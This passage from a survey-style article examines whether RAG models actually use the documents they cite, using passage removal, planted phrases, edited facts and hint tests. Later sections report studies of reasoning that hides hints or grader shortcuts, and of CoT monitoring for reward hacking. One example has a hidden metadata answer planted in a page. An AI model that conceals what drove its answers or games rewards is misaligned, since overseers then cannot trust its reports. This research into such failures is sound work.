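$$\mathcal{P}=\mathrm{JSD}\big(q(x^{\mathrm{before}})\,\Vert\,q(x^{\mathrm{after}})\big)$$

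JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

Sun and colleagues applied the scores to Llama-2-7B-chat, using responses in which people had marked claims that the documents contradicted or didn't support. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 scored higher on average for the truthful responses, while the late feed-forward networks scored higher for the flawed ones. To test whether these correlations were causal, the researchers added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the feed-forward networks associated with flawed responses while the model processed truthful ones. Both changes affected the probability of the truthful responses more than the same changes to other components did. The researchers also strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks whenever the scores indicated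 a likely error. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

This is causal evidence that the components help to produce truthful answers in these models. It is weaker evidence that they cause the models' ordinary errors, because damaging a useful component would harm good answers even if those errors had another cause. The feed-forward score measures how much a network changes the prediction, but that change may not come from a stored fact. Sun and colleagues call both scores proxies. The combined score detects flawed responses only modestly better than rival methods. It ranks a random flawed response from Llama-2-7B above a random truthful one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the best alternative they tested on the same data.

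According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2025) found that heads which favour the context and heads which favour memory can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* patched single layers, replacing a layer's activity with activity recorded in another run, and this reversed the model's preference in 72 to 85% of cases. However, both competing facts were in the model's memory, so the result doesn't establish how a model chooses between memory and retrieved text.

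### Removing or editing one passage

Users of commercial models usually can't inspect the network, but they can change the documents and run the question again. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) developed a method for doing this one passage at a time. For each question, a BM25 retriever supplied five passages. Jain and Vedam prompted the model to answer only from these passages and to return its answer, its confidence and a list of the passages it had used. They then removed one passage, replaced it with another that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy of it.

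They used HotpotQA and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA. The percentage of correct answers changed as follows:

| Change to the passage | Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA (200 questions) | Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA (100) | GPT-5.2, HotpotQA (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 54.0% | 69.0% |
| Removed | 28.5% | 39.0% | 48.0% |
| Replaced | 27.0% | 37.0% | 49.0% |
| Duplicated | 58.5% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

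In a separate run without any passages, Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so removing one important passage eliminated most of the benefit of retrieval. Jain and Vedam preferred to remove a passage that the model had listed as used and that the dataset marks as necessary, so these results don't show the effect of removing a typical passage.

Removal also raised confidence error, the gap between the model's stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the actual result (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if not). It rose from 0.422 to 0.639 for Qwen-3 8B on HotpotQA and from 0.309 to 0.408 for GPT-5.2. So the models did not lower their confidence enough to match the loss of accuracy.

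Jain and Vedam's grounding score is, of the passages a model lists as used, the share that the dataset marks as necessary. When they removed the passage, the score for Qwen-3 8B on HotpotQA fell from 0.823 to 0.392. This drop is harder to interpret because a model can't list a passage it no longer has, so some of the drop follows from the removal itself. The list is also only the model's own report, and Jain and Vedam don't claim that their method recovers the model's internal reasoning.

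The headphones example shows why the choice of change matters. The returns policy page and the assistant's memory both give 30 days. Suppose a second page, listing common questions, repeats the 30-day rule. The table compares two assistants. One reads the pages and falls back on memory only without them, and the other always answers from memory.

| What the assistant receives | Assistant that reads the pages | Assistant that answers from memory |
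|---|---|---|
| Both pages, unchanged | 30 | 30 |
| Policy page removed | 30, from the second page | 30 |
| Both pages removed | 30, from memory | 30 |
| Policy page edited to 21 | 21 or 30 | 30 |
| Both pages edited to 21 | 21 | 30 |

Only the last test clearly distinguishes the two assistants. The removal test can't, because the same number is still available from the other page if one is removed, and from memory if both are. Editing only the policy page may not distinguish them either, since the first assistant then has two pages that disagree and may choose the unedited one.

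Removing the page works better for laptops, because the page and the model's memory differ. If the assistant answers "14" with the page and "30" without it, the page changed the answer. If the assistant answers "10" after the page's 14 is changed to 10, that would confirm that it uses the number and doesn't just become more cautious when it sees a policy.

Jain and Vedam found similar redundancy in real questions. They took 51 HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had found at least two necessary passages, and removed each passage separately and then both together. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing one passage lowered the average score by 0.205 or 0.186, depending on which one, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. For about seven questions (13.7%), removing either passage alone did no harm but removing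 both did, so testing one passage at a time would have marked both as unnecessary.

Edits can mislead too. If the tester changes the period to 3,000 days, the assistant may read the page but still answer "30" from memory because 3,000 is implausible, so the new number should be plausible. The tester also needs a control, such as editing the shop's telephone number, to check that an irrelevant edit doesn't change the answer. If the model's answers vary between identical runs, one changed answer is weak evidence, so the tester has to repeat each version. Jain and Vedam didn't test edits, but Wu and colleagues' altered pages work this way.

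### Memory inside a correct answer

An answer to a complex question can combine facts from documents with facts from memory. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) looked for this mixing by dividing questions into smaller ones called facets. They divided 1,500 medical questions into 11,007 facets and 3,000 HotpotQA questions into 24,039. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B answered each facet from the retrieved text alone, from the text and memory together, and from memory alone.

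The mixed condition usually gave the best final answers. On hard HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o mini's F1 score was 0.609 with both sources, 0.411 with text alone and 0.427 with memory alone. The first score alone doesn't show whether retrieval was working well. At the facet level, Elchafei and colleagues classified the evidence as "overridden" in 28.4% of the medical cases and 42.3% of the HotpotQA cases. They classified only 7.0% and 5.8% as failures to retrieve relevant evidence, and concluded that the main problem is how models use documents, not how retrievers find them.

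But the paper labels a facet "overridden" when a model fails with the text alone and succeeds once it can use memory, which can also happen because the text lacks the answer. In the paper's worked example, the question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl later won the Heisman Trophy, an award for college football. The retriever found passages on the subject, but the models named the right player, Billy Vessels, only when they could use memory. The paper classifies both facets as overridden, though it attributes one of them to evidence that was insufficient to support the answer fully. A model that fills a gap in the evidence hasn't overridden it, so the 28.4% and 42.3% mix ignored evidence with missing evidence in unknown proportions.

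The method also fails to detect some reliance on memory. Elchafei and colleagues call a facet "robust" when all three conditions give the correct answer, which happened for 19.0% of the medical facets and 13.6% of the HotpotQA ones. The headphones question would fall into this group, and finding out which source produced the answer would again require editing the passage.

### Documents that contradict each other

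Retrieved documents often disagree with each other, and the right response depends on why. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts sets of documents into five types: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information and misinformation. A model should present conflicting opinions fairly, for instance, but correct a false claim. If the documents don't settle the question, it should decline to answer.

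Mishra and colleagues trained four open models with 7 to 32 billion weights to write a verdict on each document and name the type of conflict before answering. They tested the models on 736 new examples, of which 128 called for a refusal. Their main measure, Refusal F1, is high only if a model declines most of the questions it should and few of the others. Training raised every model's score, from at most 0.429 with any of three prompts to at least 0.826. They also trained two of the models on the final answers without the verdicts, and with a short prompt these versions did worse on every measure than the ones trained with verdicts.

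The training did less to help models choose the right answer. The share of responses that adopted the correct answer rose in only 7 of 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The benchmark also contains just 37 examples of misinformation, so it provides limited evidence about documents that are simply false.

Mishra and colleagues left conflicts with memory out of their study, but these can interact with conflicts between retrieved passages. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier experiments in which models given contradictory passages preferred the one that matched their memory. Suppose the shop's assistant retrieves the current policy, with 14 days for laptops, and an old page with 30 days for everything. It answers "30" and cites the old page. The citation supports the answer, but the assistant may have trusted that page because it matched its memory. A tester could check this by changing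 the old page to 25 days, so that neither page matches the assistant's memory. If the assistant then switches to "14", its earlier choice probably depended on the match with memory. If it answers "25", it is following the old page for some other reason, such as its position in the prompt.

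## Citations that match the answer but were not used

An assistant that answers "30" for headphones from memory can still cite the returns policy, and the policy will support the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The model answers from memory and then finds a passage that fits, perhaps just by matching words. This doesn't meet their definition of a faithful citation, which requires that the model retrieved the document and that the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

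A post-rationalised citation can also fail to support the answer. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model might remember "Berlin" and cite a document that names Berlin as the capital, or one that only praises its nightlife. A reader who opens the nightlife document will notice the mistake. But if the cited document names Berlin as the capital, the reader will find the answer supported and won't be able to tell that the model didn't use the document.

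### Citations added after the answer

Some systems write the text and its citation markers together. Others write a draft and then add or check citations in a separate step, which *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) calls post-hoc citation. In the simplest version, the model answers without any documents, and software then searches for a page to match each sentence. A page found after the model has written a sentence can't have affected that sentence, so the citation fails the causal condition whatever the page contains.

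In other systems, the model reads retrieved documents and writes an answer without citations, and software then runs a new search for pages to cite. The software picks each page because it matches the finished answer, so the citation doesn't indicate where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design as well, which is slightly too strong for individual cases because the new search may happen to return a page that the model did use. The citations can still help readers check the claims. The 2025 comparison scores both approaches on measures such as correctness, coverage and speed, none of which depends on whether the model used the page.

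A model that cites as it writes could report what it used, but nothing forces it to.

### Planting the answer's words in another passage

If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text elsewhere in the prompt shouldn't change it as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. They gave the model real questions from the Natural Questions dataset, each with five Wikipedia passages. Cohere's recommended prompt has the model predict which documents are relevant and which to cite, then write a complete answer without citations, and only then write one with them.

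The researchers took short cited phrases from the answers, such as "Emperor penguin", appended each one to another document, and ran the question again. The phrase reappeared in 63 to 70% of the new answers. Among those, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document (116 of 936), 55% when the first answer had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it.

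The last figure, which the paper's abstract presents as "up to 57% of the citations", is the rate at which planted phrases attracted a citation in the most favourable of three conditions. It doesn't mean that 57% of Command R+'s ordinary citations were post-rationalised.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. The model answers a question from five passages and must end every sentence with exactly one citation. Software takes the four consecutive words with the most characters from a sentence and appends them to a passage that the model didn't cite for that sentence. The model answers again with the same prompt, and software checks whether the new sentence that best matches the old one now cites the altered passage.

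One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. The software then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentions neither Ledger nor the film. On the second run, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

To find out how many of these citations the planted words caused, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

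$$\mathrm{Attr}=P(\mathrm{cite}\mid\mathrm{planted})-P(\mathrm{cite}\mid\mathrm{control})$$

On Natural Questions, the citation moved for 52 of 371 claims and for none in the control, so the attributable rate is 14.0%. The control has to be zero in this version because deleting the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model always picks the most probable next token, so it reproduces its original answer. The software had chosen the passage because that answer didn't cite it for the claim.

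The rate was 9.1% on QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many answers, and 14.8% on HAGRID. Both datasets draw on Wikipedia. The rate was 2.9% on RAGTruth, whose passages come from the wider web and whose answers are longer. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences matters, but a rate from one dataset shouldn't be treated as a property of the model.

The control without planted words matters most when the software plants words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. Without planting, the model cited all of these passages somewhere in its new answer, because the software had selected them for being cited. With planting, Khan and Bhuyan found that it cited 79 to 90% of them, so this high rate is not evidence of post-rationalisation. On Natural Questions, planting lowered the count from 69 of 69 to 58 of 69, a drop of 15.9 percentage points. When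 they counted only citations for the sentence that supplied the words, planting raised the rate by 10.6 to 19.7 points, although only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate.

This artefact probably doesn't explain the high figures for Command R+. Wallat and colleagues say they counted citations for the planted statement, not citations anywhere in the answer. But they kept only the answers in which the phrase reappeared, which shrinks the denominator. In Khan and Bhuyan's control runs, the four words reappeared in 60 to 74% of answers. If all 52 moved citations fell within 60% of the 371 claims, the rate would be about 23%, still far below 57%. The model, the length of the phrases and Cohere's multi-step prompt are more likely causes of the gap.

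### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan interpret their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia datasets. The experiment shows only that four words were enough to redirect the citation in those cases. The model may have taken Ledger's name from passage 1 in both runs, in which case the original citation was faithful and only the new one is wrong. A citation that doesn't change may also point to a passage the model never used. The share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised could therefore be higher or lower than one in seven.

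Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more innocent explanation. The prompt tells the model to use only the passages and to give exactly one citation per sentence. If someone appends "returned within 30 days" to the shop's page of opening hours, that page contains something close to the claim about headphones. A model that cites the page may be following the instruction to cite a passage where the claim appears, and the one-citation rule prevents it from also citing the policy page.

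This excuse works better for some planted phrases than for others. "Heath Ledger plays the" leaves out the role, so the cartoon summary still doesn't establish that he played the Joker in the film. The excuse would be stronger for a four-word phrase containing the whole answer. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check a sample by hand to see how often each case arises. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a tendency to cite whatever comes last could account for some of the effect.

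### Agents trained to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan's main question was whether training with outcome rewards makes citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward. One was Search-R1. The others, ReSearch and R-Search, also learn from rewards for correct answers, and R-Search receives additional rewards for steps in its search. All four models received the same five passages and the same prompt. The table gives the rate at which citations moved to a previously uncited passage:

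| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was detectably better than the base model. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but statistically significantly so only on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). When the researchers planted the words in a passage from an unrelated question, R-Search was not significantly worse on any dataset.

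The result is unsurprising because none of the rewards depends on which passage a sentence cites. But Khan and Bhuyan's claim that rewarding correct answers "buys nothing in citation faithfulness" is stronger than the data support. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, and a fall of that size would halve the base model's rate on Natural Questions. The confidence interval for Search-R1 on that dataset runs from −6.9 to +4.2 points, so training could have reduced the rate by a third without the study detecting it.

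The agents also couldn't search, although they had been trained to issue queries over several turns. They had to answer at once from passages they hadn't chosen. Search-R1 declined 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The comparison therefore leaves out many of the questions on which an agent's training would matter most. It also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it didn't include a model trained on the same data by other means.

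Developers can reward citations directly, but they usually reward them for supporting the answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a judge scores a search agent on whether the documents it cites contain every step needed to reach the answer, and subtracts points for irrelevant citations so that the agent can't earn a high score by citing everything. In the headphones case, an agent that answered from memory and cited the policy page would still get full marks.

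Khan and Bhuyan suggest planting words during training and penalising the model when its citation follows them. This wouldn't need a judge. However, a model could learn to disregard stray fragments at the end of passages while still answering from memory, so the developer would need a different test to check whether the training had worked.

### Editing the fact instead

Changing the returns policy from 30 days to 21 tests the causal condition more directly than planting words does. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) made similar edits, mostly to dates, in *Cited but Unused*. They found a number that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number and from memory if it repeated the original, and they discarded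 answers that gave neither.

For example, the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote 1977 and cited three of them. The year is correct, but the citations are unfaithful because the model did not take it from those passages. When asked when the first iPhone appeared, the same model followed an edited passage and answered 1967, which is false but does depend on its source.

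In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of claims that came from memory rose with model size, from 1.2% at 0.5 billion weights to 13.3% at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7% (70 of 446), about twice that of the Qwen model of similar size. In the four largest models, 89 to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, close to the rate for claims from the passages, so the presence or absence of a citation does not show where a claim came from.

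These rates are sensitive to the edit. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A model could then read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" while the text underneath said 2029, and the researchers would wrongly count its answer as coming from memory. Editing the titles too, and excluding questions that contained the number, cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The size of the change also mattered:

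| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Models are more likely to reject a date on the page when it is implausible, just as GPT-4o rejected a tenfold overdose in ClashEval. A model might well use the page when the date is right and reject it only when the date is absurd, so some of what the test counts as reliance on memory is reasonable scepticism about a bad source. The smallest edits therefore give the closest measure of where the original answer came from.

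In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the edited date along with the one it remembered and an objection that the source seemed wrong. These answers don't fit either category, but Abbas and colleagues counted them as coming from the passages because they assert the edited date. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

The researchers also ran an entailment model on the claims and their citations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the entailment model did little better than chance at distinguishing claims made from memory from the rest. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That explains well why the headphones citation would pass, but it can't explain this result. The edit had removed the remembered number from every passage, so none of the 35 citations attached to claims from memory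 pointed to a passage that contained it, and an accurate checker should have caught them. The test therefore shows that the checker is weak, as well as the deeper limit that a passage can support a claim even if the model didn't use it.

Abbas and colleagues got better results from the model's own predictions, by measuring how much its uncertainty about the disputed number changed when they removed the passages. Averaged over the six models, this measure ranked a random claim from memory above a random claim from the passages about 79% of the time. But the researchers had specified which number the software should examine. When the software examined every number in an answer, the figure for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76% to 67%.

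Even with the number identified, more than half of the flagged claims were false alarms for every model. This is because the signal detects what a model knows, and a model that knows an answer may still take it from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could state the relevant number without any passages for 220 of its claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them.

Removal tests face the problem of duplicated evidence described earlier, and the way a study scores them can create an apparent gap between citation and use. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) give an example in *ProvenAI*. A model with ten retrieved passages answered whether the directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Removing one of the passages it cited had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output. The score for removing a passage r combines the change in the answer's words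 (Δa) with the change in its citations (Δc):

$$\phi(r)=0.8\,\Delta a(r)+0.2\,\Delta c(r)$$

A passage counts as influential if its score reaches the median for that question, provided the median is above a minimum, so about half of the ten passages will normally qualify even if their effects are small. Since the model could cite only two, at least three uncited passages would usually count as influential in any example. Faizan and Alharthi ran their system on 7,405 questions but switched off the removal test for that run, so neither the run nor the example shows how common the gap is.

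### What draws a citation to a passage

When several pages support the same claim, some other factor must determine which one the model cites. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied this in *CITECHOICE* with a search agent built on GPT-5.4. They saved the agent's searches for everyday questions and picked out 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They rewrote one page in each pair, either as plain prose or with headings and lists, and had the model write the final answer again with the rest of the record unchanged.

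The rewritten page received 2.69 citations per answer as prose and 3.12 with headings and lists, but the total number of citations didn't rise. The format had no clear effect on whether the model cited the page, since the estimated increase of 4.5 percentage points could be due to chance. Selvam and Ghosh measured which page received credit but not which one the model relied on. Still, if layout can shift citations between pages with the same facts, the number of times an answer cites a page is a poor guide to how much the page contributed.

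They also repeated some of the runs without changing anything, and 15% of the decisions to cite or not cite the page were different. Khan and Bhuyan could derive their control because their model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Anyone who tries the planting test on a commercial model whose answers vary between runs has to measure how often citations change by chance.

Two studies looked for the internal process that produces citations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda. In one run, the prompt included a document that read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". In another, the document was an unrelated sentence of the same form. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it used it. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model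 more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence with a full stop.

Changing the model's activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Activity at the answer mattered less than the researchers expected. They conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the document and the question, and that it may cite and answer in parallel. In a follow-up test, they weakened the components involved, which removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations and only slightly reduced the number of correct answers.

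Name matching would explain why a planted "Heath Ledger" attracts a citation, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the model uses something better. The helpful sentence named Uganda and a randomly chosen replacement usually wouldn't, so "this document mentions Uganda" and "this document answers the question" were almost always true together. Testing a sentence about Uganda's population, which names the country without answering the question, would help separate the two. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they couldn't check how far the answering and citing processes overlap.

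Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found evidence against the idea that models just look for a matching document after they answer. For *Context or Knowledge*, they gave four models a one-sentence document and a question and, after the models answered, asked whether the answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge. Between the answer and the second question, they altered the model's cache, the stored vectors through which it refers back to earlier text.

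In the main experiment, removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed its report. If a model had answered "Paris" from memory and the researchers then inserted a document naming Paris as the capital of France, the model still reported answering from memory. When they replaced the stored vectors for the question and answer with those from a run that was worded identically but had a different document, the report always changed to match that run. The models evidently used information left over from answering.

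That information might record only whether a relevant document was available, not whether the model used it. Given a document that names Paris, the models reported the document as their source, but they could also have answered correctly without it. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't separate the two possibilities. They also kept only runs in which the first report was the one they expected, and they studied one-word reports, not citations. For the headphones question, a model could report "document" just because the policy page was in the prompt when it answered.

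### Choosing the quotation before writing

In another approach, quote-first generation, the model selects passages from the documents before it writes the answer, which then has to follow from those passages. Wallat and colleagues mention one such method, *Attribute First, then Generate*, by Slobodkin and colleagues (2024). For the headphones question, the assistant would first copy "30 days for everything else" from the policy page. Software would check that the page contains those words, and the model would then write its answer from the quotation.

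*Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026) describes a practical version for extracting facts from legal documents. A model copies the words that support each fact, such as "15 March 2024" for the date of an offence. Software finds those words in the original document and gives them an identifier that later stages refer to. Each value can then be traced to an exact place in the judgment, rather than to the judgment as a whole. The task also suits the method because a model is unlikely to remember a particular defendant's blood alcohol level. In a general question-answering system, the model could much more often draw on memory instead of the quotation.

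Putting the quotation first prevents the simplest form of post-rationalisation, in which the system attaches a source to a finished answer. But the model may already lean towards "30" when it reads the question, and then pick a line that agrees. It can also ignore the quotation when it writes the answer. A tester could check for this by changing the quotation to "21 days" before the final step. This edit is much easier than in ordinary RAG if the model sees only its chosen quotations at that point, because there are no titles or duplicate pages that might still contain the old number. The test covers only the final step, not how the model chose the quotation.

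Requiring very precise citations may lower their quality. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared citations to sentences, paragraphs and longer units in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, using models with 8 to 120 billion weights. Attribution quality was usually best at about the length of a paragraph. It was 2 to 97% higher at the best length than with single-sentence citations, with a median of 40%, while the correctness of the answers hardly changed. A sentence can lose its meaning without its neighbours. For example, "30 days for everything else" is useless unless the reader also sees that the line before it concerns laptops. The study didn't test whether the models used what they cited, so it doesn't show which length is best for faithfulness. According to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), most work on grounded text generation still cites whole documents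 or paragraphs.

Researchers have tried related ideas on explanations, with mixed evidence. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) has a model explain its input and then answer a reduced version of the question. With a further prompting method added, the faithfulness score of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 0.780 to 0.890, but the uncertainty intervals (0.61 to 0.96 and 0.72 to 1.06) mostly overlap. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) applies counterfactual checks to a system that reviews suspected money laundering. Software removes a critical piece of evidence, and the system is scored on whether its explanations and citations change appropriately. It scored 0.57 with retrieval alone and 0.76 with the full method. Both results concern explanations of a decision, and neither study compared quote-first answers with ordinary cited ones.

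## Whether the written reasoning reflects how the answer was reached

A thought in a trace, like a citation, is the model's account of how it reached its answer. For the headphones question, the shop's assistant might write "The policy gives 30 days for everything except laptops, so headphones have 30 days" and then answer "30", even if it had settled on 30 from memory before reading the page.

Researchers test written reasoning in two ways. A causal test changes something in the run, then checks whether the change appears in the reasoning or whether the answer depends on it. A consistency test compares the text of neighbouring parts of the trace from an unmodified run. Consistency tests take less compute because they need only one run, and researchers have begun to train search agents on the scores. However, a causal test is needed to establish that the reasoning is faithful.

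### Hidden hints

One causal test is to put a hint towards an answer in the prompt and, when the hint changes the model's answer, check whether its explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). When this pushed a model towards (A) on a new question, its explanation usually gave other reasons for choosing (A) and didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a larger test on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions from the MMLU and GPQA datasets. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes this as the most comprehensive evaluation up to then, and cites growing evidence that written reasoning is often unfaithful.

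To score a hint test, researchers ask each question with and without the hint. They keep the runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer, because the hint probably affected those, and count how many mention it:

$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{runs that switch to the hinted answer and mention the hint}}{\text{runs that switch to the hinted answer}}$$

Suppose a model given hints switches its answer on 60 of 200 questions and mentions the hint in 20 of those 60 runs. The rate of mentioning the hint is then 33%. But models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. If 10 of the 60 switches would have happened without the hint, the hint caused only about 50, and the rate is closer to 40%.

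A low rate can have a partly innocent explanation. The hint may lead the model to reconsider an option, find a sound argument for it and write that argument down. The written reasoning then gives the argument accurately but leaves out the hint that prompted it. The rate also covers only the questions on which a hint changed the answer, and the model was probably least sure of those.

*Lie to Me* extends the method to open-weight reasoning models from several families and tests two predictions. The first is that disclosure differs between families because of how developers trained the models, not just their size. The second is that models disclose some hints less than others, particularly an answer left in a question's metadata or a hint that lets the model exploit the grader. The second prediction is plausible because mentioning such a hint amounts to admitting a shortcut, and training may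 have discouraged such admissions. If the prediction holds, written reasoning is least informative about the influences a reader would most want to know about.

A tester could adapt the method to a search agent by hiding the hint in a retrieved document. Suppose the visible policy gives 30 days for headphones, but a note in the page's metadata reads "correct answer: 21". The assistant switches to "21" and writes in its reasoning that the policy gives 21 days, so it cites the right page but misreports which part of it produced the answer.

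### Changing the reasoning itself

Hint experiments test whether the reasoning mentions an influence on the answer, while Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut Claude models' chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the final answers changed. According to *Lie to Me*, they found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

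For example, a customer who bought a laptop on 1 March asks for the last day she can return it. The assistant writes that laptops can be returned within 14 days and that 14 days after 1 March is 15 March. If a tester deletes the second step and the assistant still answers "15 March", it didn't need to write that step out. But the step may still describe the calculation accurately, because the assistant can add 14 to 1 internally and then write down what it did.

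Inserting a mistake into the thought is more informative when the answer changes to match it. If the tester changes "14 days" to "10 days" and the assistant answers "11 March", the answer depends on the thought. If the assistant still answers "15 March", it may have ignored the thought, or it may have noticed the error by rereading the policy page. The second explanation matters more for search agents than for models that reason without documents, because the correct fact is still in the prompt.

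A tester can tell which source an answer came from by giving each source a different number. For headphones, the assistant's memory contains 30 days. The tester changes the number to 21 on the page and to 25 in the thought, then lets the assistant finish. An answer of "21" comes from the page, "25" from the thought and "30" from memory. The contradiction between the page and the thought may change how the assistant behaves, so the test works best alongside runs that edit only the page or only the thought.

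### Reasoning that is useful to a monitor

Companies that deploy these models often ask how monitorable a model is, which is a less demanding test than whether its reasoning is faithful. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits it, even if the rest of its reasoning leaves a lot out.

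*CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, gives evidence that incomplete reasoning can still be useful. While training a model more capable than GPT-4o on coding tasks, the researchers used GPT-4o to check it for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. GPT-4o caught far more of the hacking when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. The paper leaves open whether the reasoning was fully faithful.

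OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* warns that this advantage may be fragile to changes in training methods and data, and to further scaling. OpenAI has since released many of its tests so that other developers can report results, and has added scores for models from o3 to GPT-5.4 to their system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than its predecessor's, based largely on adversarial tests.

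This kind of monitor would be little help with the headphones question because it looks for misconduct, and an assistant that answers from memory and cites a page that agrees has not committed any.

### Comparing neighbouring parts of a trace

Zhou and colleagues designed a consistency test for search agents that scores each point where the model moves from one kind of text to another.

| Score | What it compares | Main method |
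|---|---|---|
| Think-search | A thought and the query after it | Claude Sonnet 4.5 or an entailment model |
| Information-think | Retrieved text and the thought after it | Claude Sonnet 4.5, or a smaller model trained to imitate a Claude judge |
| Think-answer | The last thought and the answer | Software looks for the answer's words in the thought |

The definitions of consistency are stricter than the tests for it. Under the information-think definition, a thought is consistent only if it is a valid summary of the retrieved text or a valid deduction from it. In the test, the judge checks only whether the reasoning "considers" that text, so a thought that discusses the text but misreads it could pass. The think-answer definition first requires everything the agent gathered to support the answer, but then narrows this to the last thought, so an answer can pass by repeating a mistake in that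 thought.

One of the paper's examples is hard to judge. Search-R1 had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The search returned an article about the banker Walter Sachs, which names his parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The model wrote that the results contained no information about her husband or his title. Zhou and colleagues mark this as a contradiction of the evidence. The statement is wrong about the husband, whom the article names, but the article doesn't give his title, so that part is accurate. The reasoning also clearly takes the article into account, since it describes the results as mostly about Walter. The model then repeated its query and answered "partner", which is how the article describes Walter.

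The researchers tested three sets of agents that others had trained with outcome rewards. These were Search-R1, ReSearch and a newer agent called DeSA. The table gives the scores of the versions with 7 billion weights on Natural Questions, with accuracy measured as an exact match to the reference answer:

| Agent | Accuracy | Think-search | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
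| Search-R1 | 0.480 | 0.935 | 0.685 | 0.808 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 0.488 | 0.906 | 0.241 | 0.032 |
| ReSearch (base version) | 0.396 | 0.869 | 0.707 | 0.877 |
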